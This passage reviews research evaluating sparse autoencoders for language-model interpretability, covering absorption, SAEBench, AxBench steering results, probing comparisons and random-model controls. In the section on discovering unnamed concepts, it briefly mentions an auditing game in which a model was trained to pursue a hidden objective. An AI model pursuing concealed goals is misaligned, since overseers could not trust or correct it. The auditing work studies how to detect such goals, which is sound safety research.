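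SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored higher than SAEs with 4,096 on both board measures, though they looked no better on the usual measures, loss recovered and L0. The researchers used the board measures to test p-annealing, a new training method that replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of h^p over the latent activations h, and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty for an activation of 4 is only 1.32 times the penalty for an activation of 1, so the total comes close to counting active latents. P-annealed SAEs had about the same coverage as gated SAEs, even where the gated ones recovered more of the loss.

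*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) again compared SAEs and probes on OthelloGPT and favored SAEs, arguing that probes mainly detect features useful for classification. SAEs have an advantage for someone exploring an unfamiliar model, because a probe finds only what its labels describe, but this helps less when someone is looking for a particular feature.

### Dictionaries built from labels

Games may be too unlike language for these results to carry over. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, a May 2024 preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda instead looked for known answers in a language task, indirect object identification, which Cunningham and colleagues had used to compare SAEs with PCA. GPT-2 small has to use three facts to complete a sentence with the right name: the repeated name, the other name and which of them came first. Makelov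 and colleagues labeled sentences with these facts and used the labels to compute a supervised dictionary, whose directions represent those facts by construction.

They then put supervised dictionaries and SAEs through three tests:

1. Replace the activations with the dictionary's copies and see whether the model still does the task. Then keep only what the copies miss, added to the average activation, and see whether the model fails.
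2. Change one fact, such as the name that should come next, by removing and adding as few dictionary directions as possible. A search picks the directions separately for each sentence, so nobody has to interpret them first.
3. Check whether individual latents fire on sentences that share a fact, using the F1 score.

The SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task. SAEs trained only on sentences of this type could change a fact with fewer edits than SAEs trained on general web text, but both kinds controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. The comparison favored the supervised dictionary because it used labels. Still, its results showed that a few directions are enough to control this behavior, so the task itself doesn't explain the SAEs' weaker results.

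Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs made two kinds of mistake, and reproduced both in toy models. When an activation carried two facts and one was slightly stronger, the SAE tended to learn only the stronger one. It also tended to split an either-or fact, such as which name came first, among many latents with no clear meaning.

### The latent that missed "short"

*A is for Absorption*, a September 2024 preprint that later appeared at NeurIPS, gives the clearest example of a latent that seems to have an obvious meaning but doesn't. The researchers asked Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of single words. They compared linear probes for each letter with the latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

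In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them, and its F1 score is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its top examples don't suggest any connection to spelling in general.

The researchers showed that latent 1085 supplies the missing letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the usual amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before repeating the test.

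The researchers reproduced the problem in a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When they made feature 1 appear only together with feature 0, latent 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and latent 1 learned the sum of the two directions.

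The new code has a lower sparsity penalty, as with the latents for mathematics and algebra, because it uses one combined latent instead of two separate ones. It is just as accurate because feature 1 never appears alone, so it doesn't need its own direction. Training favors the combined latent whether the loss adds up activations or counts active latents, which explains why the new designs of 2024 didn't solve the problem. The toy model also has fewer features than dimensions, so superposition isn't the cause. The problem didn't appear in Conjecture's toy data because the features there appeared independently once their probabilities were set.

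To measure absorption in real models, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly even though none of the main latents for the letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases where several latents together represent the letter or the main latent activates weakly. It also fails after layer 17, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to another token.

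Absorption is a bigger problem than ordinary feature splitting for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", and a researcher can easily find both and combine them. But nobody examining latent 6510 would know to look for "short", and lowering the detection threshold wouldn't help, because the latent's activation on that word is zero.

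### More features per dimension

Charlie Steiner and others objected in 2022 that Conjecture's toy data, with two features per dimension, made the problem too easy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave four recent types of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0, which nobody knows for a real model.

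When all the features were equally common, the k-sparse SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Another type, BatchTopK, found a close match for only three of the 3,200, although its copies accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers expect in language, the copies from all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance. The k-sparse SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common. Conjecture had seen accurate copies with wrong directions only when the penalty was too weak, but here they occurred at the correct sparsity.

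### From Anthropic's tests to SAEBench

By mid-2024, researchers had several new SAE designs but no agreed way to choose among them. In its August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic tried two automated tests. In the first, Claude saw the passages that most activate a latent, then two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. Claude had to say which sentence activated the latent. In the second, Claude saw top passages for two latents and had to match a new passage to the right one. The new designs did better than the original SAE, but the tests couldn't distinguish among the new designs.

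The team chose its measures partly by checking that they improved when the training loss of ordinary SAEs improved. Earlier experiments gave it good reason to expect this, but tests chosen this way could hardly show that the loss was a poor guide to SAE quality.

In *SAEBench*, released as a preprint in March 2025 and published at ICML that year, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues assembled a wider set of tests and trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. Bart Bussmann and others had first described two of these types, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, on the Alignment Forum in 2024. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number per token is fixed, as Gao and colleagues had wanted. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

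| Measure | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text using the SAE's copies | BatchTopK best below an L0 of 100, ReLU worst |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description which passages activate a latent | Generally improves with dictionary size |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can classify a labeled concept, such as sentiment | Matryoshka best at the usual L0, ReLU best overall above 200 |
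| Absorption | How often other latents take over from a first-letter latent | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Whether edits can place Paris in Japan while its language stays French | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but spares other subjects | ReLU comparable to newer types |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a classifier that confuses profession with gender | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
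| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms only the classifier for that class | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |

Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, although they recovered less of the loss than k-sparse or BatchTopK SAEs. Their design may explain why they resist absorption. If a small inner dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", it must use the general latent to represent the S in "short".

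Loss recovered also conflicted with other measures. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealed ones but had more absorption. Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had higher interpretability scores, but in most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR. The best L0 also depended on the measure. SAEs did best on TPP and RAVEL at L0 values above 400, far higher than researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the curve of loss recovered against L0 is necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and advised against combining the measures into one score.

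The ranking may not hold for every model. On the smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE lost its advantage on SCR. The researchers suspected that a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work.

### Testing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin, who had helped write both SAEBench and *A is for Absorption*, ran each test repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth on artificial data with 16,384 planted features.

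SCR and TPP did badly. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. For the planted data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features and their true activations. At the standard setting of 10 removed latents, this SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at that setting had almost no correlation with how closely the dictionary matched the true features. SCR's correlation was 0.65 on the main dataset, but it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how he generated the data. He recommended that researchers stop using both measures.

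This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins came from SCR and TPP. The other three are more secure. Sparse probing scores tracked the planted features fairly well. RAVEL's overall score was stable, but Chanin couldn't test it on planted data because RAVEL needs a real language model. He left absorption out of the audit because it measures one specific fault rather than general quality.

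Small differences between SAEs are harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each round of training. Only seven of the 34 scores he tracked showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random variation, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The best of the other three came from the larger version of sparse probing. A small improvement reported from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

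### Agreement between training runs

Conjecture's third check relied on the assumption that dictionaries of the right size should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a preprint released that January. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

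ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the older design, agreed with each other more than k-sparse SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. But k-sparse SAEs reconstruct activations better, and they recovered the most planted features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Nanda's two SAEs agreed on a direction that represented no concept. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way of breaking up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

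*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026) gives a less discouraging account of the other latents. Across models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE designs, the latents that reappeared from run to run accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Their individual directions changed between runs, but groups of them tended to occupy the same low-dimensional regions every time, so they were not simply noise.

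For example, suppose activations vary within a plane and no pair of axes gives a sparser code than any other. One SAE may learn directions at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 45 and 135 degrees. Each direction's best match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so MMCS would indicate substantial disagreement even though both pairs span the same plane. The researchers reproduced this effect with planted features, where SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual directions within it. Low agreement can therefore mean that the SAEs have found the same structure but divided it differently, which Conjecture's check did not allow for.

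### Canonical units

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, its latents might not be the smallest parts of the model's representations. Bussmann, Sharkey, Nanda and three others raised this problem in a 2024 forum post. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

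*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any dictionary could be a complete list of indivisible features. The study first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that had a similar role, while others improved the reconstruction when added, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether latents are indivisible, the study used meta-SAEs, which often broke latents from a large SAE into combinations that matched latents from a smaller one. Enlarging a dictionary therefore adds missing information but also creates latents that combine parts the smaller dictionary already had.

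The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the meta-SAE result, because it comes from a measured improvement in reconstruction. The meta-SAE result is harder to interpret. A meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse descriptions, so it may share the biases of the SAE it analyzes. Splitting the Einstein direction into parts shows that it has something in common with the directions for other physicists and other Germans, but the model might still use it as a single unit. To settle this, researchers would have to change each part separately and see whether the model responds.

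Leask recommends that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Choosing the size by task means giving up Conjecture's 2022 goal of finding the one correct size.

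## Comparisons with simple methods and random controls

From early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as making a model write about a given subject or catching harmful requests. Others trained SAEs on networks with random weights, or fixed parts of the SAE at random values, to find out how much learning is needed to reach the usual scores.

### Steering and detection on AxBench

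*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a model to prompting it, a comparison Anthropic had not made in its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. The team, mostly at Stanford, released the benchmark as a preprint in January 2025. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs.

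For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. Most of the competing methods learned from these 144 examples. The simplest, difference-in-means (DiffMean), needs only two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ the average on texts without it, the direction is

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The dot product of w with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model toward the concept. For the SAE, the researchers used the latent whose Neuronpedia label had supplied the concept. They also tried the latent that best separated the 144 examples, regardless of its label.

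The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept. Some were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, such a text might be about a dental bridge. The score is AUROC, as in Huben's Othello experiment.

For steering, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers altered its activations. Another language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. With a, b and c for the three grades, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

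3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

or zero if any grade is zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
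| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Detection depended heavily on how the researchers chose the latent. The dictionaries evidently contained good detectors for most of the concepts, but the latent with the matching label was often not one of them. Wu and colleagues accept that this is partly because the labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. With labeled examples, however, counting words works about as well as using the best latent. Word counts may have benefited from patterns in how the model wrote the examples, but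 they are still a very low standard for comparison.

Using examples to choose the latent did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly, and the linear probes are the clearest case. SAEs lost to DiffMean by much less than to prompting. In a concept-by-concept comparison that counted ties as half a win, DiffMean had a 59% win rate against the SAE, and prompting had a 94.5% win rate.

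### A reply with new labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs because of how it selected and labeled the latents. They relabeled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, whose users tag each post with its subjects. For each pair of latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the share of its tokens on which the latent fired exceeded a threshold. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They discarded tags with few posts and latents with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the best 50 pairs for each forum.

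With these latents, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, and the original SAE latents had scored less than 0.2. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the model's makers had trained it to follow instructions.

The match with LoRA is uncertain because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scores rose with the new tags, probably because a subject like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical Neuronpedia label, so LoRA's score might have risen too. The paper's best counterargument is that its latents nearly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept, while latents with Neuronpedia labels remained far behind. Easier subjects alone would not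 obviously close that gap.

They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all concepts, while they chose a strength for each latent. This cannot explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept. How the latents were selected probably matters more. AxBench sampled from the list of labeled latents, so it measures how well steering works when someone trusts an ordinary label, while the reply measures the best 50 pairs that a search with labeled data could find in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Even with their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones. Both results can be right, because the dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, but a user needs labeled data to find them. DiffMean can use such data without an SAE.

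Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, reports that SAE-based steering beat prompting on one task, making a model write one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as a question about causes or about alternatives. Morise combined 100 latents, chosen to shift the latents' firing rates toward their rates on examples of the desired kind. On Gemma-2-9B, this worked better than a written instruction for five of the seven kinds. But it required at least 10,000 examples of each kind, and the reported scores are the best across a range of steering strengths. The same language model filtered the examples and judged the results, which may have favored the method that learned from those examples. The method also does not use the meaning of any individual latent.

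### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so a probe can get no more information from the latents than from the activation itself. Latents might still help when labeled data are scarce. With ten examples and thousands of coordinates, many directions separate two classes perfectly, but most of them fail on new data. If a single latent already represents the concept, the probe has far fewer candidate directions to choose from.

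Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and identifying basketball players. They worked mainly on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the model's raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and a small neural network.

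When researchers try many methods, the one with the best test score may owe its lead to luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task using validation data, as a practitioner would have to, and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They then made the data worse in four ways.

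| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

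In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

In one of the translated tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it did not fire on the French translation. Anthropic had found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same subject in several languages, but this latent did not, and a user would have had to test it in French to find out.

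An October 2024 note from Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had used the highest value of each coordinate of the model's activations, which works poorly because individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

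The researchers built a better baseline. With x_t for the activation at token t, it computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q).

Of the two learned directions, q determines how much weight each token gets, and v measures the concept at that token. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either one token or all tokens, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

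In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once they had looked hard for a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also call the results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. The paper compared eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement from the newer ones, so the better curves of 2024 had not clearly led to better probes.

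The researchers acknowledge that probing is a hard test for SAEs, because even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a small advantage over a probe trained directly for the task. The results are strong evidence against using these SAEs as ready-made classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether their latents correspond to real features.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar conclusion on a safety task. In a March 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that linear probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training data. The team was impressed by how effective the probes were and how little compute they needed. Because of this result and parallel work, it reduced the priority of basic SAE research for the time being. The post and the probing paper are only partly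 independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But the team had developed gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope, so it had little reason to be biased against the method.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

All these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named. DiffMean and linear probes need such a concept, but an SAE learns its latents without one. Wu and colleagues note this difference and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. A researcher might find an unexpected concept with an SAE, then collect examples of it and train a detector that needs less compute.

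Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind. One involved a dataset for distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, where one of the best latents fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. The SAE was not necessary for the discovery, because this check did not require knowing the answer in advance.

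The other discovery was of mislabeled sentences in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences even when they were labeled grammatical, and many of those sentences were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

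The SAE latent may have done better on the disputed sentences only because it fits the original labels less closely. A classifier that copied those labels perfectly would get every disputed sentence wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right, so any classifier with a looser fit has an advantage on these sentences. Across all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences with undisputed labels. Logistic regression also identified many of the mislabeled sentences.

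SAEs have an advantage that these examples don't test well. They can show several separate differences between two classes, while a classifier's single direction mixes them all together. People can also look up the labels in public dictionaries without doing any new work.

The evidence from more realistic investigations is mixed. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. SAEs helped with the search, but semantic search, which looks up texts by meaning, was also a good baseline. Samuel Marks and others had earlier used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier that guessed people's professions, but deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. It is reasonable to argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown problems, since nobody can train a probe for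 a problem they haven't thought of. To support this argument, researchers would need to show that investigators find more such problems with SAEs than with good search tools in the same amount of time.

### SAEs on random transformers

The second kind of comparison tests the scores themselves. Anthropic found in 2023 that SAE latents from a scrambled one-layer model got higher automated scores than latents from the trained model. Heap and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in January 2025, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of the trained models and of four altered versions. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each token.

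| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the same average and spread as the learned ones | Learned |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, as above | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | The model's own starting values |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector every time a token appears |

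The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and a language model wrote an explanation of each. It then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained models' scores than to the noise control's. Most standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar for random and trained models. The exception is loss recovered, which isn't meaningful for a random model because the model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

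The noise control helps explain why. In the other networks, including random ones, a given token always starts as the same vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. An SAE can therefore learn latents for particular tokens, and these latents are easy to describe. In the noise control, a token has no consistent vector for the SAE to learn.

Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are already sparse sums of directions, x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

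Wx = (WD)z.

The output has the same sparse code z, with WD as its new dictionary, so an untrained layer preserves structure in the text. With toy data, the researchers found that a small random network with ReLUs can also preserve this structure and may strengthen it. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

The test extends Anthropic's warning about automated scores to much larger models, but it does not show that trained and random models yield the same latents. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models it tended to stay low, probably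 because many of their latents were simple token detectors.

The noise control had consistently high entropy, so entropy is not a measure of meaning either. Tests based on what the model has learned, such as reconstructing a chess board from the latents, distinguish trained from untrained models far better.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. Besides the planted-feature test described earlier, their February 2026 paper compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

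- In the frozen decoder version, every dictionary direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's directions stay random. Training can change the threshold at which each latent fires and the dictionary direction it adds.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, dictionary directions can move, but the cosine similarity with their starting values must stay at 0.8 or more.

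The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In the paper's headline results, the restricted versions scored close to fully trained SAEs on all four measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

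These numbers seriously weaken the argument that high scores prove an SAE has found the model's features. If the directions in a dictionary were exactly right, a version of the SAE that could not learn them should score clearly lower.

These controls do not show that random directions work as well as learned ones, because each control still allows a good deal of learning. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Automated interpretability and sparse probing examine only the latents' activations, so they test the part of the SAE that is still trained.

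The soft-frozen version allows more movement than a similarity limit of 0.8 suggests. In this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The limit allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, which can raise a direction's similarity to a feature from 0 to 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical chance value. Such a direction matches the feature poorly but is far from random, so the soft-frozen results show that these measures barely distinguish rough directions from better ones.

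The frozen encoder is the most surprising control, because Cunningham's random directions had scored poorly in 2023 even with a threshold. Sparsity may explain some of the difference. In a dictionary of this size with 160 latents active per token, the average latent fires on only 0.2% of tokens. The tokens furthest along even a random direction may have enough in common for a language model to describe them. In one version, the researchers also drew their random directions to match how real activations vary, so those directions already contained some information about the model.

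Training time is another possible reason for the small gaps. The SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, far fewer than Anthropic used in its one-layer study or OpenAI used for its largest dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues found that reconstruction error stopped improving early, while the dictionary directions were still near their random starting points. They suspect that SAEs reduce the error through small adjustments without changing what most latents represent. If so, their fully trained SAEs may have differed little from the soft-frozen ones, and longer training might widen the gap. The planted-feature results make this explanation less reassuring, because three of the four designs reconstructed the data fairly well without finding most of the features.

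### When opinion changed

Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, argues that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect until influential insiders began to criticize the method. In August 2024, he warned that researchers were converging on SAEs without a record of successes to justify it. In his account, SAEs dominated the field from late May 2024 until 26 March 2025, when opinion changed abruptly.

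| Date | Negative result | Researchers | First published as |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Few latents for the Othello board | Huben, co-author of a founding SAE paper | Forum post |
| January 2025 | Weak steering and detection | Wu and colleagues, mostly at Stanford | Preprint |
| January 2025 | Similar scores on random models | Heap and colleagues, University of Bristol | Preprint |
| February 2025 | No consistent gain in probing | Kantamneni and colleagues, including two DeepMind researchers | Preprint, then ICML 2025 |
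| March 2025 | Worse than probes on harmful prompts | Smith and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Forum post |

The dates are consistent with Potts's claim but do not establish it. DeepMind's post came only two months after AxBench, which is little time for a preprint to change what other people work on. Opinion might also have shifted that spring without the post. Potts notes that Anthropic seemed to move from SAEs to transcoders in the same month. Transcoders learn to predict the output of part of a model from that part's input. Anthropic's change could have influenced people as much as any evaluation did.

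A critic's standing did not guarantee attention either. Huben was clearly an insider, but his Othello result did not stop the enthusiasm that followed Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet two months later. There was also less criticism to ignore than Potts implies. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on practical tasks. One found SAE latents worse than neurons at separating facts about geography, and the other found them worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Their count left out AxBench, which was a few weeks old.

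Potts is more convincing when he says that it matters who reports a result. The DeepMind post was not refereed, and the team had not thought the material suitable for a paper, yet he and others treat it as a turning point. One reason is that the post also announced that the team, which builds widely used SAEs, would reduce its work on them. Others then had to reconsider their plans whether or not they found the experiment convincing. That is a sensible response to news about where research effort is going, though it is a poor way to weigh evidence.

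In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and now chose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on smaller test tasks. Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the posts appeared. The team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest tools, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. Under this rule, researchers would train an SAE only after simpler methods had failed at the task.

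A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work that way. This is a fair warning against judging all basic research by its immediate uses, but it is no particular reason to prefer SAEs to other exploratory methods. The DeepMind team also allows curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit their time and eventually test their findings on a practical task.
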